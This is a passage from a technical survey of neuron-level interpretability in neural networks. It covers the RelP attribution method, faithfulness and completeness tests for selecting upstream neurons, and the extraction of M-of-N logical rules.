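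Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Arora and colleagues developed the method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. They describe the coefficient as a gradient in a *replacement model*, which gives the same output as the original on the current input but has simpler slopes. For a target neuron in a model such as Llama, the procedure is:

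1. Run the model on the input and store the activations. If the baseline is a counterfactual input, run the model on that too.
2. Freeze the normalisation factor. Before each block reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. The backward pass treats that divisor as a constant.
3. Freeze the gate of the activation function. Swish is $z\cdot\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that works like a partly open gate. With $\sigma(z)$ held constant, the function is just $z$ times a number.
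4. Freeze the attention pattern. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier tokens. With the weights held constant, only the vectors pass credit back.
5. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, as it does inside a gated neuron.
6. Run the backward pass from the target, and multiply each upstream neuron's gradient by its activation or by its difference from the baseline.

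*XAI for Transformers (2022)* proposed freezing the attention pattern and the normalisation factor. This takes only a few lines of code, which detach those quantities from the gradient calculation, and it tends to make the backward pass faster. The LXT software library builds LRP into the backward pass in a similar way. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* explains that this pass also produces a relevance value for every neuron in the model.

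### Why the scores add up

A theorem of Euler's explains both the freezing and the halving. If multiplying all of a function's inputs by a positive number $s$ multiplies its output by $s^k$, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x).$$

Gradient times activation therefore conserves the output when $k=1$, as it is for any weighted sum.

For normalisation, $k$ is 0. Doubling the whole residual stream also doubles the divisor, so the normalised stream stays the same and the scores add up to zero. For example, if the stream is just two numbers, 3 and 4, and the target reads the first one after normalisation, the divisor is their root mean square, about 3.54, and the target is 0.85. Gradient times activation gives the first number a score of 0.54 and the second −0.54. With the divisor frozen, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

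Freezing the divisor leaves out an effect here, since removing the second number would shrink it and raise the target to 1.41. In a stream of thousands of numbers, a single neuron usually has little influence on the divisor, but one with an unusually large output might have more.

For the product in a gated neuron, $k$ is 2 once the gate of the activation function is frozen. Suppose the neuron's two dot products with the stream are 2 and 3. Then $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.28. Gradient times activation gives each dot product the full 5.28, so their total is twice the activation. Halving gives each 2.64. Without the halving, scores would double at each gated neuron on a path, so a path through ten gated neurons would score 1,024 times too high. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already had a rule for products that reduces to the same halving when both references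 are zero.

With these changes, every step has $k=1$ and the scores are conserved. According to *ADAG*, the scores of all the numbers in the residual stream at one layer, over all tokens, add up to the output under study. As with integrated gradients, the MLP neurons of a single layer account for only part of that total.

### What biases do to the scores

The argument above assumes that the model has no biases. The frozen example neuron gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 4, 1.5 and −2, which add up to 3.5, and the bias contributes the remaining −1. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs (2019)* describes such biases as absorbing relevance, and *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models (2020)* suggests training a model with its biases set to zero if conservation has to be exact. DeepLIFT never credits a bias, because a bias is the same on the reference input as on the actual one.

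Biases can do more harm when there are neurons in between. Take the earlier variant in which $c=\max(0,\,a-3)$ lies between $a$ and the target. With a baseline of zero, the scores for $a$ and $b$ by all routes are:

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gates (LRP, RelP) | −4 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.43 | 1.07 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.27 | 1.23 | 0 | 2.5 |
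| Removal | 2 | 1.5 | – | 3.5 |

Removing $a$ would lower the target by 2, but the frozen score has the opposite sign. If $a$ were 0, neuron $c$ would be silent in the original model. The replacement model keeps $c$'s gate open, so $c$ would fall to −3 instead. Because $c$ inhibits the target, this negative value would raise the target.

A closer baseline fixes this. With $a=3$ as the baseline, the frozen score for $a$ is −1, which equals its total effect because neither gate changes between 3 and 4 and the biases cancel. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline when the network uses ReLUs and has no biases.

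Arora and colleagues prove conservation without bias terms, which suits Llama 3.1 because its linear layers have none. GPT-2 does have biases, so a researcher who uses RelP on it with a zero baseline should add up the relevance assigned to them. If that sum is a large share of the total relevance, the scores of individual neurons are less trustworthy.

Freezing the gate also can't explain why a ReLU target is off, because the gate is then 0 and every upstream neuron scores 0, including the inhibitors that switched the target off. DeepLIFT instead gives each of the two redundant inhibitors from the earlier example a score of −0.5.

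### How well RelP predicts the effects of patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the task with Mary, John and the gift. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Using activation patching as the standard, they checked how closely attribution patching and RelP matched it in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

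For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also correlated more strongly across the other models. The gains were clear for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and smaller for attention outputs. Attribution patching was already known to work poorly on the residual stream, where activations are large and normalisation makes a linear estimate inaccurate.

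These figures don't show how accurate single-neuron scores are. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all coordinates of an MLP block's output, so each number in the comparison covers a whole block at one token, and errors in individual coordinates could cancel.

Arora and colleagues tested individual neurons on the subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured *faithfulness*, the share of the model's preference that remains when everything outside the selected set is ablated, and *completeness*, the share that remains when the set itself is ablated. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. About 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP came close to both values. RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients for the same performance, and used one backward pass instead of ten. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when they had no counterfactual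 sentences and scored against zero.

In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP about as faithful as integrated gradients for circuits of SAE features, and more faithful for circuits of neurons. However, it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's behaviour, while about 100 features explained most of it. The choice of units may partly explain the contrast with Llama, since Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of this kind used MLP outputs instead of activations.

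RelP's advantage was smaller on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the important connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues report how far the circuits were from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes and five tasks. The average was 0.08 for both RelP and attribution patching, 0.10 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random choice. They call RelP the best method on this benchmark, although its average only matches attribution patching's and comes from the best of several RelP variants. The benchmark may be less demanding because methods only have to pick the right connections, not estimate the size of each effect.

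### Scores from one neuron to another

For a target neuron inside the model, the backward pass starts from that neuron's activation. With a zero baseline, Arora and colleagues score the connection from a source neuron $s$ to a target neuron $t$ as

$$\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t}=v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two activations and the gradient comes from the replacement model. Each new target still needs its own pass, but this is manageable with modern hardware. *ADAG* reports tracing circuits for 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs.

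To compare connections into different targets, Arora and colleagues convert each score into an *attribution flow*:

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s\to t}=\frac{\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t}}{v_t}\;\mathrm{RelP}_t .$$

Here $\mathrm{RelP}_t$ is the target's score for the model's output. The fraction is the share of the target's activation that came from the source, so the flow is the part of the output that depends on that connection. In the example, $b$ supplies 1.5 of the neuron's activation of 2.5, a share of 0.6. If the neuron contributes 5 to the output, the flow from $b$ is 0.6 × 5 = 3.

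For gated neurons, the conversion also makes the sign show whether a source supports the output. Suppose a target's activation is −2 and it contributes +4 to the output. A source that lowers the target's activation by 1 has a connection score of −1, which looks like inhibition, but its flow is +2 because it supports the output.

Someone interested in only one target on one input doesn't need the flow, because it multiplies every score for that target by the same number and the order by size stays the same. The flow is useful for tracing a chain of neurons through to the output, or for pooling scores over many inputs on which the target matters to different degrees.

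### Stopping the gradient to get direct effects

An ordinary backward pass follows every path from the target back to the source, so RelP normally estimates a total effect. To estimate the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at the MLP blocks in between, which leaves only the paths through the residual stream and attention heads.

In the variant where $c$ lies between $a$ and the target, the gradient for $a$ is 1 along the direct route and −2 through $c$, totalling −1. With $a=3$ as the baseline, the total score is −1. Stopping the gradient at $c$ leaves a direct score of +1. Both scores match the effects found earlier by running the example network. The total score doesn't always match the measured effect, because it leaves out any change in the frozen gates, normalisation factors and attention patterns.

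Arora and colleagues tested which score best identifies the important connections. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores for the agreement task and ranked the connections between them in three ways: by RelP with stopped gradients, by RelP without stopped gradients, and by integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept only the strongest connections and dropped neurons left without any incoming or outgoing ones. RelP with stopped gradients did best. It reached a faithfulness of over 80% while keeping, by the paper's count, about 100,000 connections, or 10% of the candidates.

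Those two figures don't agree. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and the paper gives a maximum of 500,000 candidate connections, so 100,000 would be at least 20%. If 10% is right, there are at most about 50,000 connections. The 10% might come from counting each pair in both directions, which gives about a million, but influence in the model runs only forwards. Neurons in the circuit have roughly 50 to 100 incoming connections each on average, which is a lot for a person to read.

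The stopped version may do better because the test removes individual connections. A total score also counts influence that travels through other neurons, and removing the direct connection leaves that influence in place. The experiment again measured success by the model's choice of verb, so it doesn't show how well the scores explain any particular target neuron.

Knittel and Pfister tested direct contributions on target neurons themselves, in GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They kept the contributions from the top-ranked upstream units, set the others to their averages, and kept the normalisation factor from the original run. They then scored how well the resulting pre-activation separated the tokens on which the target was clearly active from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the top 5% of upstream units gave a score above 0.9 in most layers. In the middle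 layers, keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86.

They also compared their ranking with one based on the weights alone, which did nearly as well in three of the four GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5, it helped to include how much each upstream activation varies. The test changes only the terms that enter the target's own sum, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the same neurons from the running model, where the layers in between could respond.

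### What a frozen attention pattern leaves out

RelP can show which information an attention head moved to the target, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another. In "The secretaries near the cars", a target neuron at "cars" may depend on a head that copies the plural from "secretaries". RelP gives credit to the neurons at "secretaries" that wrote the plural into the residual stream. Other neurons may have led the head to attend to "secretaries" by marking it as the subject, but they get no credit for this, even if the target would change completely without them.

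This affects most target neurons outside the earliest layers. *ADAG* examined 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the texts that activated them most. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, so neurons in later layers depend heavily on information that attention brings from more distant tokens.

In later layers, most of the credit went to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the text's content. *ADAG* suggests this is related to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first token. The researchers excluded the marker from their analysis. They had not yet studied how MLP neurons influence the attention pattern.

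A researcher could fill the gap by treating the attention weight as a target too, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* did with integrated gradients. They could first use RelP to find the heads that contribute to the target neuron, and then find the upstream neurons responsible for where those heads attend.

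## Deciding how many upstream neurons to keep and testing the selection

Scoring the upstream neurons produces a ranked list, often of tens of thousands, and few scores are exactly zero. The analyst therefore has to choose where to cut the list, then show that the neurons above the cut account for the target neuron's behaviour.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Both measures compare the intact network with one in which some candidates sit at their baseline values. Write $m(S)$ for the target's average activation when only the neurons in the set $S$ keep their actual values, and $N$ for the set of all candidates. Then

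$$\text{Faithfulness}(S)=\frac{m(S)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}(S)=\frac{m(N\setminus S)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Arora and colleagues use these formulas with a language model's preference for the correct verb as $m$. When the target is a single neuron, $m$ is its activation, and the denominator is the total difference the candidates make to that activation. A good set still has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

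A toy network from Chen and colleagues shows why one measure isn't enough. Four upstream neurons, $A_1$ to $A_4$, feed a target through two intermediate neurons. The first intermediate neuron is on only if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both on, the second is on if either $A_3$ or $A_4$ is on, and the target is the sum of the two. The target is 2 when all four upstream neurons are on and 0 when they are all at a baseline of zero.

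| Neurons kept | Target with only these | Faithfulness | Target without these | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The set in the top row reproduces the target perfectly but omits a backup, $A_4$, which preserves half of the behaviour when the set is removed. Removing the set in the middle row destroys the behaviour, but keeping only that set does not produce it. If the target depended on $A_3$ and $A_4$ alone, keeping just $A_3$ would score 1 on both faithfulness and completeness, which is the best possible faithfulness but the worst possible completeness.

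The formulas average over inputs before dividing, so a set that makes the target far too active on half the inputs and far too quiet on the other half can still have a faithfulness of 1. The errors on individual inputs are therefore worth checking too. The ratio also becomes unstable if the target's average activation is close to its baseline value, since the denominator is then close to zero.

### Where to cut the list

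The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of neurons, such as the 16 with the largest absolute scores. This makes the list's length predictable, but the rule returns 16 neurons whether the target neuron depends on 3 or 300.

A threshold set as a share of the total lets the number of neurons kept vary with the target. Arora and colleagues used one to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining, which was the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores. That left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand as especially meaningful. For a target neuron, the total would be its own activation. A threshold can miss diffuse influence. If 1,000 neurons each supply 0.1% of the target's activation, a 0.5% threshold drops them all, although together they supply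 all of it.

The third approach searches for a set directly and makes every extra neuron cost something, for instance by minimising

$$\big|1-\text{Faithfulness}(S)\big|+\lambda\,|S|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of neurons in the set and $\lambda$ is the price of each. (Rule extraction has a similar penalty for long rules.) For the example neuron $y=\max(0,\,a+3b-2c-1)$ with a baseline of zero, keeping only $a$ gives an activation of 3 instead of 2.5, so its faithfulness is 1.2. At a price of 0.05 the best choice is to keep all three neurons. At 0.2 it is to keep only $a$. The number of neurons still depends on a setting that a person picks, though the setting now has a meaning: how much error one more neuron must remove to earn its place.

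A search like this tends to drop backup inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest perfectly faithful set needs only one input of each OR gate, so a penalty on size removes the others. Which input remains can depend on the search order or the random starting values. In GPT-2 small, they found that circuits varied less between random seeds when the search combined removal with restoration. At equal size, these circuits were also more complete and about as faithful.

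When neurons are selected separately for many inputs, the resulting lists have to be combined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied five language models on six tasks, keeping the top 10% of MLP neurons for each of 1,000 inputs per task and then looking for neurons that made the cut on at least half of the inputs. Those recurring neurons typically made up only about 4% of the list for any one input. Ablating them still greatly reduced performance on most tasks, so they weren't noise. But a single list for a whole dataset may describe most of its inputs badly, so it seems safer to select neurons for each input, or for each group of similar inputs, before pooling.

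### What goes missing with the negative scores

Arora and colleagues used a threshold that keeps only positive scores, which removes the neurons that inhibit the target. In the example, integrated gradients gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 2.86, 1.07 and −1.43. Keeping only $a$ and $b$ yields an activation of 4.5, nearly twice the real one, for a faithfulness of 1.8. Because the explanation would leave out $c$, it also couldn't show why the target is quiet on inputs where $a$ and $b$ are high but $c$ is higher.

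When a gated target neuron has a negative activation, the upstream neurons that push it further negative have negative scores. A rule that keeps only positive scores would therefore select the neurons that oppose the activation. Dividing each score by the target's activation before selecting corrects the sign.

However, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) got better results with signed scores when it ranked the attention heads of three language models on five tasks. Ranking by signed removal scores, with harmful heads last, gave an average faithfulness of 0.59 on a measure that favours small circuits, while ranking by absolute size gave 0.50. Two gradient methods showed the same pattern. Putting harmful heads last makes sense if the aim is to recover good performance, since those heads lower it, but someone explaining a neuron isn't trying to make it fire as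 hard as possible.

### Neurons that matter only together

All rules that cut a ranked list assume that the neurons with the best individual scores form the best set. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves a formula for how far that can go wrong. In the notation used here, with $r_i$ for the removal score of neuron $i$,

$$m(N)-m(N\setminus S)=\sum_{i\in S} r_i+\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\ge 2} I(T).$$

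The left side is the effect of removing the whole set. The right side is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction term $I(T)$ for every group of two or more neurons in the set. A set of 16 has 65,519 such groups. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, $A_3$ and $A_4$ each have a removal score of 0, so ranking by that score would put them at the bottom. But removing both lowers the target by 1, so their interaction is +1. In the example neuron, $a$ and $b$ score 2.5 and 1.5, but removing both lowers the target by only 2.5 because the target can't go below zero, so their interaction is −1.5.

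Interactions vanish when everything between the candidates and the target is linear. For candidates in the layer just before a simple target neuron, explaining the neuron's pre-activation meets this condition, so the contributions add up exactly. This doesn't work for candidates further back, or for gated targets, which multiply two sums together.

The interactions in a real model can be large. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* returns to GPT-2 small and the task with Mary, John and the gift, for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Ablating those 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and *raised* it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so a single score for each head could not have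 described their effect.

Trying every set is out of the question, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a way to learn which sets are worth trying. In outline, their method JuntaLearner works like this:

1. Give each candidate an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to enter a set.
2. Draw some sets of a given size, replace their activations with values from a contrasting input, and measure how much the output changes.
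3. Adjust the numbers to favour candidates from the sets with large effects.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, and rank the candidates by the adjustments recorded along the way.

Large sets come first because they are more likely to contain both a neuron and its backup. An optional step freezes some later components at their original values so they can't compensate.

Shrinking the sets in this way worked better on all three models than training on one component at a time, but only slightly better than the plain signed removal ranking. With one fixed configuration per model, average faithfulness was 0.59 for both, and the average effect of removing the selected heads was 0.65 with shrinking and 0.64 with the ranking. Joint effects evidently exist, but the heads they hid didn't change the average result much in these tests. The method's running time doesn't grow with the number of candidates,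 which would matter far more for neurons than for heads. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 15 minutes, while removing heads one by one took 97 minutes.

A precaution that takes less compute is to rank neurons with a score that changes the neurons' activations together, such as integrated gradients. This splits the credit between two redundant neurons, so both stay on the list.

### Reading a curve of faithfulness against set size

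Instead of committing to one cut, we can add neurons in order of rank and plot faithfulness each time. The example neuron is enough to show the main shapes:

| Neurons kept | Largest absolute scores first | Positive scores first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 ($a$) | 1.2 ($a$) |
| 2 | 0.4 ($a$, $c$) | 1.8 ($a$, $b$) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A value above 1 is an *overshoot*. It usually means that excitatory neurons were added before the inhibitory neurons that offset them. A dip means the reverse. Neither curve rises steadily, so a rule that stops at the first size to reach, say, 0.9 would stop at $a$ in both cases, just before the value swings. It is better to cut where the curve has settled near 1, provided completeness has also fallen close to 0.

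*MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, summarises a curve with one of two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so lower is better. Averaged over the three sizes in the table, CPR is 0.87 for the first ordering and 1.33 for the second, while CMD is 0.27 and 0.33. The second ordering, which leaves the inhibitor until last, therefore scores better on CPR, and the first, which adds it early, scores better on CMD. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR suits a search for components that make a model perform well, and CMD suits an attempt to explain the whole algorithm. Explaining a neuron is closer to the second aim.

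*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly rank a strongly harmful component near the top, since adding that component lowers faithfulness. In the table, for example, adding the inhibitor $c$ lowers faithfulness from 1.2 to 0.4. The inhibitor belongs in the explanation, and faithfulness drops only because $b$ hasn't been added yet.

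Both areas, CPR and CMD, also give most of their weight to sets that are too large to read. For a neuron in GPT-2 small's last layer, 1% of the candidates is 338 neurons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two curves for a Qwen model. The first rises from the smallest circuits onward, and the second stays at zero until about 1% of the components are included, then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rank the second curve higher. On a logarithmic size scale, with values capped at 1, the first scores 0.76 and the second 0.59. The logarithmic scale seems right for an explanation meant for a person to read.

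Even a set at a sensible point on the curve may contain unnecessary neurons. Dropping one neuron at a time and checking faithfulness can miss them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that several neurons may be removable together even when none can be removed alone. This happens with the example neuron. Suppose we accept any faithfulness between 0.75 and 1.25. Starting from all three upstream neurons, dropping $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone gives 0, 0.4 or 1.8, all unacceptable, but dropping $b$ and $c$ together gives 1.2, which is acceptable.

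### NeurFlow's core concept neurons

Cao and colleagues apply a fixed-number rule to target neurons in image networks. They define the core concept neurons of a target $a$ as

$$S_a=\arg\min_{S\subseteq\mathcal{S},\ |S|\le\tau}\big|V_a^{S}\cap V_a\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the preceding layer, and $V_a$ and $V_a^S$ are, as before, the target's top 50 image patches with the network intact and with $S$ removed. The default limit is $\tau=16$. In practice they take the 16 neurons with the largest absolute integrated-gradients scores and then test how good this shortcut is.

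The main test compares the chosen sets with random ones. For each set size (10, 30 and 50 neurons), Cao and colleagues picked 50 target neurons, five from each of ten classes, and drew 100 random sets from the preceding layer for each target. This gave 15,000 comparisons per layer in each of two networks, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. In every layer, removing the chosen set displaced more patches on average than removing a random set. Occasionally a random set displaced more, but by a negligible margin.

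They take this as a sign that the chosen sets are near-optimal, but the test is too weak to show that. In a layer of 512 neurons, a random set of ten contains on average 0.2 of the ten top scorers, and a random set of 50 contains about five of the top 50. Even a mediocre ranking would probably beat such sets. The earlier comparison with the largest L2 weights was a harder test, and the advantage there was small.

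The correlation between scores and knockout effects is above 0.6 for single neurons but weaker for larger sets, so the scores are better at identifying influential individual neurons than at predicting a group's effect. This matters for the choice to keep 16 neurons, because a group that size can already include backups that mask each other's effects.

Cao and colleagues also tested how the selected neurons affect the network's classifications, using 50 random classes. In the *retaining* test they masked every neuron in a layer except the selected ones, and in the *masking* test they masked only the selected ones. They ran both tests on single layers and on all layers from the classifier down to a given depth. Retaining the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than retaining the same number of random ones, and masking them reduced accuracy much more. At one late layer of GoogLeNet,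 masking the selected neurons brought accuracy almost to zero, while masking random ones had hardly any effect.

These tests also offer some support for keeping 16 neurons per target. With 4 or 8, the retaining results were unstable, and raising the number to 20 or 24 made little difference at most layers. Adding 50% more neurons, picked by their importance for the output, to the sets of 16 barely helped ResNet50, though it improved GoogLeNet's accuracy by 25% at one layer in the most severe version of the test. But the limit of 16 applies to each target separately. NeurFlow finds the core concept neurons for a class output, then finds the core concept neurons for each of those, and so on down the layers. The set retained in a lower layer is therefore the union of many lists and can be much larger than 16.

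The selection depends little on the arbitrary choice of 50 top patches. With anywhere from 30 to 190 patches, at least 14 of the 16 neurons stayed the same on average over 50 targets. But the test doesn't show that new photographs would yield the same neurons, because the top 190 patches include the top 50, and the patches are overlapping crops, so one photograph can supply several of them.

### Harder tests

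The retaining and masking tests measure class accuracy, which a set of neurons can support through paths that bypass the target. One can instead keep the selected neurons, set the rest to baseline, and record the target's own activation, as in the faithfulness formula above. Knittel and Pfister ran a similar test on language models, but with a much larger set. They kept the top 5% of upstream units, which would be about 1,700 MLP neurons for the last layer of GPT-2 small. A list of 16 neurons may be a good summary of what a neuron detects but still fall well short of reproducing its activation.

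A selection can beat even very large random sets and still be wrong in detail, but better controls are available. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared known circuits with random circuits of increasing size. Two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small, one for the task with Mary and John and one for choosing a later year, were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. Yet both failed all three of the paper's strict tests. One test checks whether the circuit and the intact model outperform each other equally often, as they should if they are equivalent. Another checks for unnecessary connections, and the researchers could delete about 20% of the first circuit and 50% of the second with little loss.

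In image networks, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that pruning neurons inside its circuits lowers the output score by 8.67%, while pruning random neurons lowers it by 2.35%. Pruning the circuits has a clearly larger effect, but it still leaves most of the score intact.

A more informative control uses neurons that are important for something else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks mostly did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and type. With one of the two scoring methods, however, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points, because those circuits consisted of parts of the model that every task needs. With circuits of individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit hurt it far more than ablating another task's. The equivalent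 test for a target neuron would be to remove the 16 neurons selected for a different target in the same layer. Removing the neurons ranked 17th to 32nd would test whether 16 is the right number to keep.

Ablated networks may also behave unnaturally, through the spoofing that Li and Janson described, especially when only 16 of several hundred neurons keep their values. Shi and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values could change the result. When they used values from an altered input, knocking out the whole model did less harm than knocking out either of the two GPT-2 circuits, but this did not happen when they used zeros. A result that holds with zeros, averages and values from an altered input is much easier to believe than one that appears with only one of them.

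NeurFlow computes its scores and runs its knockout test on the same pool of patches, so a set of neurons can do well on the test by fitting the peculiarities of those patches. Researchers on language models usually use separate inputs for selection and testing. Arora and colleagues tested their selections on new sentence pairs, and the study of circuits across tasks used 1,000 inputs for selection and 200 others for testing. For an image network, splitting the photographs, and not merely the patches, into two halves would provide the same separation.

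If every held-out input excites the target, a set of upstream neurons that makes it fire on everything would look faithful. *Contrasting inputs*, on which the target should be weak or silent, expose this problem. In the earlier example, keeping only $a$ gave a respectable 1.2 for faithfulness and a perfect 0 for completeness. But on the counterfactual input, where $c$ is 2 instead of 1, the real target drops from 2.5 to 0.5. With only $a$ kept, it stays at 3, because the set leaves out $c$, which caused the drop.

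It helps to use more than one kind of contrast, because pairs of inputs that differ only slightly keep interactions small but can hide relevant heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, removal and restoration ranked attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the two inputs differed by a single word. For the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers only swapped the names and 0.509 when they used different names with no repetition. But swapping the names would have dropped four heads that help detect the repeated name from the top 26, although the other contrast ranked one of them second.

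A set of neurons that passes all these tests may still not be the only one that would. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeats, but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The selection also depends on the scoring method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, neuron circuits from RelP and from a version of integrated gradients overlapped by only 0.16 for the same task, where 1 would mean identical sets. Repeating the selection on different samples of inputs, and with a second scoring method, shows which neurons are selected consistently. It is better to base an explanation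 on those neurons and report the rest as interchangeable.

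## Writing the selected neurons as logical rules

A logical rule specifies which combinations of influential upstream neurons switch the target neuron on, which a list of those neurons does not. The *head* of the rule is a yes-or-no condition on the target, such as "$y$ is above 0", and the *body* combines literals about upstream neurons.

The example neuron, $y=\max(0,\,a+3b-2c-1)$, is easy to turn into a rule if each upstream neuron takes only two values. Let $a$ be 0 or 4, $b$ be 0 or 0.5, and $c$ be 1 or 2, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be true at the higher value. The target is then active in three of the eight combinations, and one rule describes it exactly:

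$$H \leftarrow A \wedge (B \vee \neg C).$$

In words, the target is on if $a$ is high and either $b$ is high or $c$ is low. The shorter rule $H\leftarrow A$ is wrong for only one combination of $A$, $B$ and $C$. If the head is "$y$ is above 2" instead, the exact rule becomes $A\wedge B\wedge\neg C$, so the choice of threshold affects the rule as well as the scores.

With hundreds of upstream neurons, an exact rule is usually too long to read, so most methods use a short, approximate rule. A popular form is the *M-of-N rule*, which fires when at least $M$ of $N$ literals are true. With $M=1$ it is an OR, and with $M=N$ it is an AND. This form suits neurons because an M-of-N rule is a simple neuron with $N$ equally weighted inputs and a threshold.

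### Three families of methods

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers, the earliest from 1988. Like most surveys, theirs sorts the methods into three families:

- *Decompositional* methods write a rule for each hidden and output neuron in terms of the neurons that feed it, then combine the rules.
- *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and write rules that link its inputs to its outputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives TREPAN, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, as an example.
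- *Eclectic* methods look inside the network but still write rules from inputs to outputs.

Only decompositional methods normally produce rules about a hidden target neuron. A pedagogical method can do so if we treat the upstream activations as the inputs and the target as the output. *NeuroRule* (2026) is a pedagogical method that evolves a set of rules to imitate a network, with brevity as a second objective.

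Using a network's internals can make the extracted rules more accurate. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, trained networks whose neurons output only two values. Rules extracted layer by layer approximated these networks better than rules from a black-box method. However, most networks have continuous activations, so writing rules for them requires choosing thresholds first.

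### How M-of-N rules arose

In the early 1990s, the usual way to explain a neuron was to search for sets of incoming weights large enough to switch it on regardless of its other inputs, and to turn each set into a rule. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the rules tend to repeat one another.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often contain a simpler pattern. In one of their examples, a unit $A$ has three inputs, $B$, $C$ and $D$, with equal positive weights, and a fourth, $E$, with a negative weight of the same size. The subset search returned four rules for $A$, which they could replace with one: if 3 of $\{B, C, D, \neg E\}$, then $A$.

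Their method, MofN, looks for such patterns directly:

1. Group the unit's incoming links by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop groups that can't change, or in practice never change, whether the unit is on.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to plain M-of-N rules.

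For example, one unit had three links with weights around 6.1 and four with weights around 1.1. The four weak links could never change the outcome, so MofN dropped them and returned a 2-of-3 rule.

The tests used small networks that recognise features in DNA sequences. For promoters, the sites where a cell starts reading a gene, the MofN rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples, while the 322 rules from the subset search agreed on 87%. But when the network was wrong, the MofN rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time. Rules can therefore match a network closely overall and still fail to explain its mistakes, which may be the cases of most interest.

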